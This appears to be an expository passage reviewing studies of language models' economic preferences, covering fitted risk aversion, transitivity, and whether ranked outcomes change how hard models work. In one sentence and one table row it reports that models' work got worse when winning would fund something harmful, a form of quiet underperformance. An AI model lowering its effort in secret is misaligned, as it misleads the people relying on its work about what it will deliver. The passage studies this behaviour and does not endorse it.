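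Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies. The researchers scored a portfolio as

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. This difference is large enough to matter. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. A model prefers the second if β is below about 0.0076, so the most and least cautious models would choose differently.

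The study mainly tested whether the models ranked portfolios consistently and measured how they traded return against risk. All twelve models favoured portfolios with a higher return and less risk, and between 86% and 100% of the chains of comparisons were transitive, depending on the model. Two of the other tests have misleading names. "Completeness" measured whether a model answered with one of the labels offered, so it couldn't detect a gap in the model's preferences. "Independence" measured whether adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, which it often did. The study did not test von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

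The scoring formula, the expected value of *x* − β*x*² where *x* is the return in percent, fitted many of the models well, but it shouldn't be treated as what they value. With a β of 0.0114, the highest in the study, the function peaks at a return of about 44%, so taken literally it means that the most cautious model would rather earn 44% than 60%. The formula summarises choices between the portfolios on offer, and we have no reason to trust it for a choice between two certain returns.

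Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched them closely. Developers can therefore make a system's choices fit a particular utility function, at least in a narrow area, without waiting for inconsistent systems to lose out to competitors.

Afriat's test of budget choices comes closer to testing the second condition, coherent trade-offs between resources. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using it on language models with budgets for groceries, retirement savings or time, and keeping the model in one role throughout each set of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such tests can diagnose problems in a trained system but are not evidence that it has a stable utility function. The original theory assumes a single buyer with real budgets, while a language model only reads a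 description of a budget and writes an answer.

### From answers to actions

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

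This is strong evidence of a consistent ranking, but a simple rule may explain much of it. In the questions that weren't about policy, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different groups, so a model could do well by usually choosing the larger number. The method also counts a refusal to choose as half a vote for each option, so a gap in the ranking looks like indifference.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

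The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts, to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strongly urges the model to do well | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
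| Funds something harmful | Has no sponsor | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from 50%, which is what we would expect if the outcome made no difference. The models could have done better, because urging them to try harder improved their work. Some consequences did affect their work, which got worse when success would fund something harmful.

A utility maximiser could do equally good work for two outcomes it values differently, because it might make extra effort for both or for neither. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The effort is worthwhile if a tenth of the outcome's utility is greater than the disutility of the effort. But Zhou and Ackerman used 8,400 pairs of prompts, with outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each ranking. If the models were weighing outcomes against effort, some of these pairs should have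 included one outcome that was worth the extra effort and one that was not.

The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. A stranger's unlikely promise might not lead a person to write a better essay, even if that person sincerely prefers saving a hundred lives to saving one. So the rankings could still be meaningful, although the experiment shows that we can't infer from a ranking what a model will work for.

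Fitted utilities are better at predicting what a model will choose or recommend. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.
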